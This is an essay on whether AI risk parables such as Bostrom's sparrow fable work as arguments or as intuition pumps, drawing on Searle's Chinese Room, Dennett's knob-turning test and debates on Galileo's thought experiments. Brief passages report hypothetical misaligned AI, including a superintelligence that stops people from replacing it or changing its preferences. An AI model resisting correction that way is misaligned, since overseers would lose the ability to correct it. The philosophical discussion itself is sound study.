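# Whether AI risk parables are arguments or intuition pumps

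## What are AI risk parables, and what would make one an argument?

An AI risk parable is a short invented story meant to convey a general claim about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Writers have produced dozens of them. One of the best known is "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", which Nick Bostrom placed before the preface of his philosophy book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them. It could build nests, care for the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, an elder, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Scronkfinkle objects that the flock should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming sounds hard and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should find the egg first. The flock leaves to search, while two or three birds stay behind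 to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. They fear the others will return before they succeed.

Bostrom leaves the ending untold and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

### Three ways to take the sparrows

A reader can take the fable as an illustration of a point that Bostrom argues elsewhere. In the preface, he writes that a machine with more general intelligence than a human brain could become very powerful, that controlling it looks difficult, and that humanity will probably get only one chance. Later chapters discuss whether catastrophe is the default outcome and how AI might be controlled. One argument map, *Superintelligence as existential risk*, lays out the book's case without the sparrows and gives chapter references for its claims. For example, it cites chapter 9 for the claim that selecting an AI's motives is the only control method with a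 chance of averting a takeover. If the fable is an illustration, the book would offer the same reasons without it.

Someone else may take it as an argument by analogy. In such arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Here the argument might be that the sparrows resemble us in wanting a powerful helper they do not know how to control, and they ought to study taming before they fetch the egg, so we ought to study control before we build the machine. A version that predicted disaster, rather than just advising caution, would need the reader to supply something extra, because Bostrom never says what the owl does.

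Some of the fable's early readers treated it this way. When Katja Grace opened the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014) on the discussion forum LessWrong, the commenter John_Maxwell objected that the sparrows would do better to raise young owls, experiment on them and kill them before they grew large, since nobody would learn much zoology without animals. Another commenter, lukeprog, replied that Alan Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed, and that physicists were studying quantum computing without quantum computers. A third, gallabytes, said the cases differ because people make an AI from scratch, so if all goes well it will be "born tamed". Ben Pace, who sounded impatient with all this, allowed that not all analogies are perfect but said this one was still useful for getting the main point across, which defended the fable as an illustration rather than as the argument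 Maxwell and lukeprog had been testing.

The fable can also make readers feel danger. Bostrom never writes that owls eat sparrows, but readers know it and most of the birds seem not to, so it is unsettling to watch them chirp. In *Book Review*, the blogger Terence Eden (2026) wrote that the fable "should be the end of the discussion" and then asked Scronkfinkle directly why the others had not listened. It is hard to tell from those lines whether Eden had accepted an argument, felt a threat, or both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that works on people's intuitions in this way.

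### What the stories are usually about

Most AI risk parables concern misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In most of them, the system is also too capable for anyone to correct. The danger depends on both conditions. A thermostat with the wrong target is only a nuisance, because its owner can unplug it.

A scene from the serial novel *Soul Bound* separates the two parts. A commenter posted it beneath *AI Fables* (2023), a forum post in which a fiction writer using the name Bard asked for more such stories. A man named Wellington shows a singer, Kafana, three genies. She asks the weakest for a tasty sausage and gets one on a plate. The second is stronger and malicious, and when she asks it for a sausage, the sausage arrives through her head. More careful wording only leads to other deaths, until she tells the genie to read her mind and do what she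 would approve of if she understood all the effects. The last genie is friendly, but he grants a single wish and soon grows too powerful for anyone to stop. Kafana asks him to maximise human happiness, and sees crowded cages of people on drug feeds. She can keep rewording her wish to the malicious genie until she gets the aim right, but she would have no second try with the friendly one.

Bard writes that stories of djinni and golems suit the case in which a machine does exactly what people tell it to do rather than what they want, which AI researchers call outer misalignment. Bard also wanted a fable for inner misalignment, in which developers may specify the right target but training still leaves the system with some other aim. One commenter, who had written genie stories, thought the old kind had become a trap. Developers train today's deep learning systems rather than writing their behaviour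 line by line, and this commenter thought nobody can make a superintelligence want a particular thing. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people might yet find a way to give such systems particular orders, in which case the wording of the wish would matter a great deal.

The claim that people could not correct the system depends on its abilities. Bostrom writes in his preface that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), who have both led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AIs that do not hate humanity but pursue "weird, strange, alien preferences" until no humans are left. They fear machines smarter than humanity collectively, and were not worried about the AIs that existed when they wrote in early 2025.

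### Who writes them, and what for

Many of the stories come from people who also write about AI risk in ordinary prose, and many appear on forums. LessWrong's *Parables & Fables* collection held 53 posts in November 2025. Not all of the posts are about AI; the collection includes Yudkowsky's "A Fable of Science and Politics" as well as his "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". Two of the most popular are Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) and Richard Ngo's "The ants and the grasshopper" (2023). Bard's post led to a competition. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports that it drew between 33 and 40 entries over about two months, and that a writing retreat produced about 21 more stories and scripts. A few authors work outside the forums. *Agent 002* (2025) is the Warsaw economist Jakub Growiec's second story about how AI might destroy humanity.

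The parables' stated purposes differ more than the stories do. Yudkowsky and Soares open many of their chapters with parables because the stories may convey some points more simply than other prose would, and because they add a little levity to a heavy subject. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* partly to think through what he expected to happen if alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, turned out to be hard. Unlike a fable about sparrows, his story could be compared with his own forecasts. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes more competently and the outcome is worse, each by enough to put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile.

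In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Bostrom described his aims for the whole book, though not for the fable itself. He wanted to draw attention to the risk, break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and give people a more realistic picture of the future. He guessed that his attempts at poetic wording came from wanting readers to look up from the soil in front of them. He also said he was trying to bring more precision to subjects in which people had felt free to make things up because they sounded good.

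Bard has thought hardest about why anyone should use fiction for this. Bard, self-described as "allergic to propaganda", wanted stories to carry smaller ideas that readers could use to reach their own verdicts, rather than deliver a verdict such as "alignment research is great". Bard also distinguishes conveying an idea from conveying an intuition. A reader can agree within seconds that AI systems will probably have an alien psychology, yet keep picturing them as people, because humans are used to modelling other humans. Showing characters who encounter something alien might break that habit. (Growiec's prologue also begins by complaining that the gods and aliens humans invent behave like humans of the period.) Bard says only that fiction "might help", and offers no test of this.

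Damon Sasi, who discussed the post with Bard beforehand, wrote in the comments that fiction lets readers borrow a character's way of seeing. He wanted at least one story about somebody who faces a threat to the world while mostly getting on with daily life. Such a story would help people cope with a belief, but need not give them any grounds for it.

### Arguments, premises, morals and mappings

An argument is a set of premises that somebody offers as reasons for a conclusion, whether or not they are good reasons. "The bakery will be shut, because it's Monday and they never open on Mondays" is an argument even if the speaker has the wrong day.

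A premise is a claim that a conclusion depends on. People often leave premises unstated, and these are called hidden premises. A father who says "take an umbrella, the sky is black" relies on the hidden premise that black skies tend to bring rain.

The word "offers" matters in the definition of argument because saying what follows from a claim is different from putting the claim forward as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proposition that frogs are mammals implies that frogs are not reptiles, but it would be odd to give the first as a reason for believing the second. Storytellers do not put their events forward as true. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their first chapter with gods playing a board game for control of life on Earth, and say in the opening sentence that nothing like this ever happened. If that parable contains an argument, its premises must include something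 besides what the gods do.

The moral of a parable is the general claim that its author means to convey. A mother whose son keeps shouting "fire" for fun may tell him about the boy who cried wolf, whose moral is that people stop believing those who raise false alarms. She may state the moral or let him work it out. Bostrom left it to the reader in the sparrow fable. The commenter gallabytes, who had just praised the fable as a very clean introduction to AI risk, tested whether readers would understand it by giving it to a number of acquaintances, along with the title of the book. Most did not come close to the intended message and were more likely to see a story about the "futility of subjugating nature to humanity's whims". The test was casual, and gallabytes did not say how many people took part, but the result led gallabytes to worry about making the case to laypeople. When Oxford University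 Press published the extract on its blog as Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), it gave readers more help by adding an introductory sentence about building machines that surpass our general intelligence.

That sentence supplied a mapping, the claim that the characters and events of a story correspond to particular things in the real world. A manager who calls her office a football team is proposing a mapping in which she is the coach, the rival firm is the other side, and the referee probably has no counterpart. In the sparrow fable, the flock stands for humanity, the owl for a superintelligence, and taming for the control problem, a phrase Bostrom uses in the fable's last lines. It is unclear what the neighbourhood cat stands for.

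A thought experiment is an imagined case designed so that our judgment of what would happen in it, or what we should say about it, bears on a general question. A teacher uses one when she asks a child who has grabbed a toy, "How would you feel if he had taken yours?" The case doesn't have to happen for the answer to count. A parable can also be a thought experiment, provided it gives the reader something to judge. In the sparrows' case, that might be whether Pastus is right to put the egg first.

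Bostrom turns a different parable into an argument in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which is about ageing, not AI. In the story, a kingdom feeds trainloads of people to a dragon until engineers build a missile that can kill it. Bostrom sets out his reasoning under the heading "Moral". The people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon; our situation with regard to ageing is "closely analogous and ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning that it has the same moral structure; therefore we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. Because he states the mapping between the fable and our situation as a premise, critics can dispute it directly.

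### Persuading and giving a reason

Whether a story persuades people is a separate question from whether it gives them a reason. Suppose a woman watches a film about a plane crash and cancels her flight. The film changed her mind but gave her no information about how often planes crash. Her brother then shows her the accident statistics, which are relevant, but she still stays home.

Philosophers of argument make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes persuasion as an effect that arguments usually aim at, but that people often achieve by other means. Good arguments do not reliably persuade. Some experiments show that they often sway people, while other research suggests that they do little to change beliefs that people regard as part of who they are. So the number of people a parable persuades does not show whether it contains a good argument.

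Disputes over AI parables tend to shift between whether a story gives reasons for its conclusion and what effect it has on readers. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. That complaint is about reasons, and it would stand even if the book convinced every reader. Praise for the stories is often about effects. In *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest*, the organisers, who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, call stories a key part of how the movement has grown. One of their examples is Bostrom's dragon fable, which they say seems to have been extremely influential for a prominent entrepreneur who later gave tens of millions of dollars to related causes. The entrepreneur could confirm that influence, but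 whether the fable's moral is right depends on whether ageing is enough like a dragon.

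## What is an intuition pump, and how can a reader test one?

Dennett first used the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticize John Searle's story about a man locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. Searle, an American philosopher, meant the story to show that running a computer program is never enough to make a machine understand anything. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and their debate shows what Dennett meant by the term and how he thought a reader could test such a story.

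### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. When people read about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying, they can tell that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer whether he ate it, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

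Searle asked what it would be like to do what the program does. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, so the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and the third comes with more rules about which symbols to send back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his replies answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

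The people outside also give him stories in English, which he reads and answers questions about in the ordinary way. Searle found it obvious that he would understand the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Yet he would be doing everything with the Chinese that the computer does, so he concluded that the computer does not understand its stories either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

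1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The story of the room supports the claim that Searle could run the program without understanding. A reader who doubts that claim can reject the conclusion without finding a fault in the logic.

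Many critics made an objection known as the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and walk around outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that he could hardly see how anyone outside "the grip of an ideology" would think that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand what the person alone did not.

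### Dennett's complaint, and his second thoughts

The journal printed Searle's paper with 27 responses. In one of them, "The Milk of Human Intentionality", Dennett called the room an intuition pump, a device that he said provokes a family of intuitions by producing variations on a basic thought experiment. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the concept, quotes the passage. Dennett wrote that such a device is typically a persuader or a teaching tool for getting people to see things your way once you have seen the truth, and not an "engine of discovery". He said he loved to use intuition pumps himself but that people could abuse them, and he thought Searle had got his favourable intuitions from a misleading presentation.

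Dennett's later accounts of that first use differ slightly. In *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he recalled using the term derogatorily, calling Searle's Chinese room "not a proper argument but just an intuition pump". In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he complained that some thinkers had taken the term to be dismissive. He had meant to dismiss Searle's pump, not pumps in general, but the word "just" made that easy to miss.

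Dennett's opinion of intuition pumps in general rose over time. In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, he still contrasted them with thought experiments like Galileo's, which present strict arguments as imagined cases. An intuition pump leads readers to an intuitive judgment instead of a formal conclusion, and its author designs it to keep their attention on the important features. By the mid-1990s he was calling pumps the real legacy of philosophy. His examples included Plato's cave, Descartes's evil demon and Hobbes's state of nature. He knew of no philosopher who thought any of them was a logically sound argument, but he valued them because they structure how people think about a problem. In his 2013 book, he judged some pumps excellent, some dubious and only a few "downright deceptive".

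The book says a well-made pump can be valuable in two ways. If its intuitions are reliable and convincing, it blocks a tempting mistake. If they still seem dubious, it may help people notice what is wrong with its presuppositions. Suppose a manager defends a pay scheme by describing two imaginary workers, and her colleagues feel the result is unfair but can't say why. They may look again at the workers and notice that neither has children. The example fails to defend the scheme, but it shows them something she left out.

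Dennett also applied the term to fables. In the video talk *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he compared intuition pumps to Aesop's fables because they are little stories with a moral. Other philosophers define thought experiments more narrowly. *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* requires the hypothetical case to fall within the domain under discussion, which excludes mere analogies such as Plato's cave. By that standard, the Chinese Room is a thought experiment about programs, because the man in it is running one, but Bostrom's sparrow story is not a thought experiment about AI, because it contains only birds. Dennett would still call the story an intuition pump, but its readers have to judge how well the owls correspond to machines, as well as what happens to the flock.

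### Turning the knobs

In 1981, Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with a commentary. Hofstadter suggested treating a pump as a tool with many settings and turning all the knobs to see whether it still produces the same intuitions. If changing a detail that ought not to matter makes an intuition disappear, that detail was probably producing it. For example, a landlord may feel sure that a tenant who is three days late with the rent deserves eviction. If he loses that feeling on learning that the tenant is his nephew, something other than the lateness had convinced him.

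Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in their reflections on *Minds, Brains and Programs*, listed five knobs and said others might find more. To show how much the knobs matter, they compared the room with a case that the philosopher John Haugeland had put to Searle. In it, a woman's neurons can no longer pass chemical signals to one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have sent a signal, he tickles the next one, so her brain works exactly as it would if she were healthy.

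| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Accuracy: the level at which the simulation copies the brain | Concepts and ideas | The firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain |
| Who is inside | A human-sized man | A minute demon |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the neurons |

Searle said that the woman still understands. Neither the man nor the demon understands the conversation, but Searle judged one case by what the man understands and the other by what the woman understands. Hofstadter and Dennett took this as a sign that he accepted the systems reply when the settings made it easy to accept.

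However, the comparison turns all five knobs at once, so a reader has to turn each one separately to find out which of them changed the verdict.

Searle himself turned the knob for material. He replaced the paper with water pipes, and had the man open and close valves in a pattern that matched the synapses of a Chinese speaker. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. Two years later he used millions or billions of old beer cans, rigged to levers and powered by windmills. The cans bang into one another in the pattern of a thirsty person's neurons until one pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Few readers will believe that the system is thirsty. The verdict is the same for paper, pipes and cans, but it reverses for living neurons. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned the knob slowly, by imagining surgeons who replace brain cells one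 after another with chips that do the same work. He asked whether Searle would say that the patient went on talking as before but at some point stopped meaning anything. It is hard to say where that point would be.

A reader can vary how accurate the simulation in Searle's Chinese room is. Schank's program worked with concepts such as restaurants and tips, but a finer simulation might copy every neuron, or even every particle. Some AI researchers thought that a machine copying a Chinese speaker's neurons would surely understand Chinese, even if Schank's program did not. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about the room, but blamed the kind of computation going on inside it and favoured networks more like the brain. Searle thought greater accuracy made no difference, because his system of water pipes already copied the brain neuron by neuron and, in his view,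 still didn't understand Chinese.

**Size.** Hofstadter and Dennett imagined the woman's brain enlarged to the size of the Earth, with the demon as big as a man and slowed to a human pace. They thought that anyone who had credited her with understanding before should still do so. Leibniz had also used enlargement in the *Monadology*, but to opposite effect. He imagined a thinking machine so large that a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, and said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Scale alone seems irrelevant to whether something thinks, but enlarging a thing makes its parts much easier to picture than the whole.

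One knob controls **who is inside**. The man in the room is our size and speaks our language, so readers ask what he understands. With the demon, they are more likely to ask what the woman understands. The knob can also be set to something inanimate, so that nobody is inside. The philosopher Margaret Boden pointed out that a computer's processor, unlike the man, is not a conscious agent, and that Searle's readers take the viewpoint of the part that carries out the instructions.

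Hofstadter and Dennett joked that the room is so slow it would produce an answer once a century with luck, and it is hard to think of anything that slow as somebody to talk to. The Churchlands made a similar point with a man who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light is false. He is waving it far too slowly to produce visible light. His mistake is easy to see only because physicists understand light much better than anyone understands how understanding works.

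In the 2013 book Dennett added another knob, the level at which a person describes the program. Described symbol by symbol, the program looks like pointless shuffling. At a higher level, a reader can think about what a system would need to hold a conversation, and at that level Dennett found the systems reply "obviously correct". He concluded only that Searle's story had failed to prove strong AI impossible, not that Schank's sort of program understood anything or ever would.

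### Bits, slips and meaning

Searle wrote a furious review of *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He had written "bits of paper", but the book's commentary quoted him as saying "a few slips of paper" and used that phrase five times in all. He called this a fabricated quotation that "runs dead opposite" to what he had said.

Dennett apologised that June in a letter to The New York Review of Books and promised to correct the phrase in future printings. He denied that the mistake mattered, and wrote that the case against Searle would need no other change because "bits of paper" was misleading enough. He argued that a person with some bits of paper does not sound very different from a person alone. He invited readers to imagine instead a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like something that might have powers its parts lack.

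Searle replied that he had always made clear that the program would fill a very large number of bits of paper. He also thought its size was irrelevant, because the man has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shapes) but no semantics (a way to attach meaning to them). A system as big as the Library of Congress would have the same problem. More paper would add symbols and rules, and Searle said nobody had even begun to show how meaning could come from those.

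Thirty years later, Dennett wrote in a footnote that if changing "bits" to "slips" could transform the machinery, that proved his point about how sensitive the story was. This is a little unfair to Searle, who complained that the misquotation attributed to him a silly opinion about how large the program would be. Searle never said that his verdict on the room depended on the word.

Searle's point about meaning is a serious reply to the knob test because it separates his argument from the story. Dennett (1987) quoted the argument in full in *Fast Thinking*. The argument, which does not mention the room, held that programs are purely formal, that syntax is neither equivalent to semantics nor enough to produce it, and that minds have mental contents, so having a program is never enough for having a mind. Dennett said the room was only an intuition pump, not the argument, and quoted Searle calling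 it a "parable" meant to remind people of something rather obvious. When Searle later demanded to know which of the three premises he rejected, Dennett answered that he had already dealt with all of them in 1987.

If the room is only a reminder, a critic can discredit it without refuting any of the three premises. But then someone who doubts that syntax is never enough for semantics will want another reason to believe it, and for many readers the room was the reason. Dennett noticed that many of Searle's supporters were much surer of the conclusion than of the steps, and treated criticism of the steps as nitpicking.

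### Which changes ought to matter?

Searle also replied to the case of the woman and the demon, saying that she understands because the demon restores her brain's power to produce understanding. He can therefore accept that she understands without accepting that paper or beer cans could. On his theory, turning the material knob should change the verdict, just as filling a car with water instead of petrol should change whether it starts.

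Dennett's favourite knob was speed. In *Fast Thinking* he imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body in time to avoid trouble, and he thought that this alone might justify calling it literally a mind. Dennett therefore treats speed as part of what makes something intelligent, whereas Searle thinks it makes no difference how fast a machine shuffles symbols that mean nothing to it.

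The test can therefore show what an intuition depends on, but not whether the intuition should depend on it. Judging that requires a view about the subject, which is what people disagree about in a dispute like this one. The commenters who discussed Bostrom's sparrows had the same problem. One objection was that people make an AI from scratch. That difference might well matter, but rereading the fable couldn't settle whether it does, because the answer depends on how much control developers have over the goals their systems end up with.

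To narrow the choice, Dennett proposed the rule of thumb that a thought experiment's usefulness is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". He had no patience with questions such as whether a calf identical to a shark, atom for atom, would be a shark, or whether water that a demon turned solid by smiling at it would be ice. Defenders of such cases pointed out that Galileo had left friction out of his thought experiments. Dennett accepted that example and based his rule on the contrast between it and the cases he rejected.

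The rule counts against Searle's man who memorises the whole program. Hofstadter and Dennett guessed that he would have to absorb millions or billions of pages of symbols, and thought it absurd to suppose anybody could. Searle granted that no normal person could do it, but said this was irrelevant. Hofstadter and Dennett themselves readily used a demon who leaps between synapses in trillionths of a second, and the rule counts just as much against him.

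A story can also become more or less realistic over time. In 1980 no program could pass for a Chinese speaker, so readers had to imagine one. Language models now hold fluent conversations in Chinese, so that part of the story is ordinary, but the man who runs the program by hand is still fanciful.

A reader who applies Dennett's rule to a fable has to decide which departures from reality affect the conclusion, as well as how large they are. The same difficulty came up with the knobs. Sparrows do not hold meetings, but a reader can replace them with a committee of villagers and keep most of Bostrom's story. It would matter much more if the real helpers that the owls stand for were nothing like owls.

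### When two sturdy pumps disagree

Some intuition pumps still work when a reader changes almost any of their details. In one of Dennett's, a small girl says "Daddy is a doctor". She understands this to some extent, but perhaps not the difference between a doctor and a quack, and Dennett uses the story to argue that understanding comes in degrees. The story works just as well if the father is an actuary, or if the girl is replaced by an adult learning a new subject.

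An intuition pump is less convincing when an equally sturdy story supports the opposite view. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons, he argued, would find it implausible that their squirting chemicals produced somebody who understood English. They would be wrong, since Cole does understand English. As in Searle's story, a part does not understand and the whole might, but here readers already know that the whole does. Cole concluded that people should not trust the intuitions of whoever is carrying out the process.

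Cole's example weakens the step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". It does not show that the room understands Chinese, and Searle could still say that Cole is made of the right material to understand, while the room is not.

*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* suggests comparing how much of the range of knob settings each intuition holds over. On the essay's reading, Dennett thinks neither pump should serve as an argument if two opposed intuitions each hold over a large share. That seems reasonable, but nobody has a way to measure the shares. A person can invent as many variations as she likes that support the intuition she prefers, and the list of knobs has no natural end.

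Dennett also chose by asking what an intuition leads to. He admitted that he could not disprove the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that consciousness poses a special "Hard Problem". He found the intuition behind it potent, but said that it generated no striking predictions and explained nothing otherwise baffling. This is a sensible test for a theory, and it means that evidence from outside the two stories would have to settle the matter.

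*Bunzl on Sorensen's Thought Experiments* notes that people's verdicts about personal identity, such as whether someone survives a transfer into another body, shift easily with how an author presents the case, but verdicts about Gettier cases do not seem to. In a Gettier case, a person has a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when she reads the right time from a clock that happens to have stopped twelve hours earlier. Bunzl's explanation was that Gettier cases involve inference, whereas the transfer cases involve imagination. If so, a reader could expect a story's verdict to be steadier when it follows from stated facts than when it depends on picturing how something would feel. The Chinese Room involves both, because the rules are explicit but the reader also has to imagine being the man.

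### Can a pump be part of an argument?

Some philosophers use "intuition pump" for bad thought experiments, and look for criteria to separate them from legitimate ones. Others see much less difference between stories and arguments. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, holds that thought experiments in science are merely picturesque arguments, and Rowbottom, in *Intuitions in Science*, calls them "argument pumps". Dorbolo (2006), in *Intuition Pumps*, treats the idea as central to Dennett's view of how philosophy changes, which suggests that Dennett didn't mean the term only as an insult.

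An intuition pump can support a premise in an argument, even though Dennett said in the 1990s that pumps are "not arguments, they're stories". In the Chinese Room, Searle's story produces the intuition that he would not understand Chinese, and his argument uses that claim as a premise. Dennett objected to the way Searle had produced the intuition. If the intuition had survived changes to the story's details, the Chinese Room would have been the sort of pump that Dennett later praised for blocking a tempting error, and a reader would have had some reason to accept the premise.

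So on Dennett's later view, a story can be both an intuition pump and an argument. The first label describes how the story affects its audience, and the intuition it produces may still support a premise, well or badly. A critic who calls the sparrow fable an intuition pump still has to show which detail alarms the reader and why that detail should not count.

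## Are thought experiments arguments, and can their verdicts be trusted?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about whether thought experiments are more than arguments told as stories. They keep returning to Galileo's thought experiment of tying a light ball to a heavy one and letting them fall.

### Galileo's falling bodies

When the magazine Physics World polled physicists in 2002 on the most beautiful experiments of all time, Galileo's work on falling bodies came second. He is supposed to have dropped objects of different weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and seen them land together. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, points out that Galileo probably never did this, and that a cannon ball dropped through air does land before a musket ball. Galileo's best case against Aristotle, who held that heavy things fall faster than light ones, needed no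 tower:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones. (Aristotle's claim, assumed for the sake of argument)
2. If somebody ties a slow-falling body to a fast-falling one, the pair falls at a speed between the two, because the slow one holds the fast one back.
3. A cannon ball tied to a musket ball weighs more than the cannon ball alone.
4. So the pair falls faster than the cannon ball alone. (From 1 and 3)
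5. The pair also falls more slowly than the cannon ball alone. (From 1 and 2)
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so premises 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true.
7. Premises 2 and 3 are true, so premise 1 is false.

Galileo's argument needs a further step to show that all bodies fall at the same speed, though many accounts treat this as already shown. Brown himself notes that if red things fell faster than blue ones, tying two red balls together would not make anything redder, and no contradiction would follow. The philosopher John Norton's version of the argument therefore needs an extra premise, that a body's speed depends only on its weight. Norton called the final step without that premise "a clumsy fudge or a stumble".

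Galileo's early work shows how much the extra premise matters. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, traces the thought experiment to an unpublished manuscript of about 1590, in which Galileo applied it only to bodies of the same material. He then believed that in a vacuum, bodies fall at speeds proportional to their density. This is false, but the tied balls cannot refute it. If lead is tied to wood, the density of the pair lies between the two, so the theory predicts an intermediate speed without contradiction.

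Galileo used the same thought experiment again in 1638, and by then he had reached the right law with the help of observations. He reported that a ball of gold falling 100 cubits through air would finish less than four fingers ahead of a copper one, and that such differences shrink as the medium gets thinner. He also argued that lead gets further ahead of an inflated bladder the longer they fall, which a fixed difference in density could not explain. The thought experiment had ruled out one wrong answer, but he needed facts about real falling bodies to choose among the rest.

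### Norton's case

Norton claims that thought experiments in science are "picturesque argumentation". He means that anyone can rewrite a scientific thought experiment as an argument, with its hidden premises stated, and reach the same result. He also means that performing a thought experiment consists of working through an argument, although the reader may not notice.

Norton's main reason for the first part is empiricism, the view that people can learn about the world only from experience of it. Someone imagining cannon balls gets no new experience, so he can only rearrange what he already knows, and arguments are how people do that while preserving truth. Galileo's second premise fits this well, since in the early manuscript he defended it with everyday examples, such as a piece of wood that falls more slowly when tied to a bladder. Norton also says he has never found a scientific thought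 experiment he could not rewrite as an argument.

For the second part, he asks what else could explain such an exact match. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he compares it to the case of a clairvoyant whose pronouncements never go beyond what is printed in a high school yearbook, where most people would conclude that she had read the yearbook.

Norton has another argument that does not depend on empiricism. Thought experiments sometimes go wrong, but scientists still use them reliably, so there must be some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Readers judge a thought experiment from the text, so they must be able to recognize a good one without knowing that Einstein wrote it. Not every detail of the text matters, however. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box, and the result is the same whether the box is wood, steel or brass. Norton concludes that a good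 thought experiment has a structure that supports its result and details that an author can change freely. Logicians describe arguments the same way, as a form with replaceable content.

On this view, the details that make a story vivid do not support its conclusion. Norton imagines a motor that turns a generator, which sends current back to the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows power to spare. The machine is easy to picture, but it violates conservation of energy. A reader who checks whether the meter could be copper instead of brass is turning a knob, in Hofstadter's phrase, but will not find the fault that way, because the false premise is the meter's reading.

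### Two stories, opposite answers

Norton tests every theory of thought experiments on pairs that reach contradictory conclusions. The ancient philosopher Archytas asked what would happen if he stood at the edge of the universe and held out a stick, and concluded that the universe has no edge. Aristotle imagined an infinitely long line rotating, could find no first moment at which it would cross another infinite line, and concluded that the universe is finite. At least one of them made a mistake, and a good theory should help readers find it.

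Norton's most instructive pair of thought experiments comes from special relativity, in which a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion than the same object at rest. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod fits exactly. The rod then moves towards the slot at a slant, far from any gravity. For an observer on the plate, the moving rod has shrunk, so it passes through, but for an observer on the rod, the moving slot has shrunk, so the rod is too long to pass.

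The rod can't both pass through the slot and fail to pass through it. Norton writes out the reasoning and finds the mistake in a premise few people would think to state, that the scene looks the same from the rod as from the plate, with the two objects swapped. In fact, if the rod and slot are parallel for the observer on the plate, they are tilted relative to each other for the observer on the rod. The tilt lets a longer rod through a shorter slot, so both observers see it pass. Moving objects really do get shorter, although it is natural to blame the contradiction on that claim.

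The example supports Norton's method, because listing the premises exposed an error that was hidden in the picture. It also shows the method's limits, since a reader who knew no relativity could have listed the same premises and still rejected the wrong one.

### Seeing a law of nature

Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, give people direct insight into laws of nature. He argues that Galileo's theory replaced Aristotle's without any new data, and that it is not a truth of logic, since things might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. He therefore thinks that Galileo perceived the law with the mind's eye, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive facts about numbers. He does not claim that this perception is infallible, any more than eyesight is.

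In reply to Norton, Brown supposes that whenever someone judges one person to be bigger than another, a scientist can show that the bigger person has more molecules. The match might be perfect, but nobody judges size by counting molecules. In the same way, Norton might be able to rewrite every thought experiment as an argument without showing that people who perform thought experiments are arguing.

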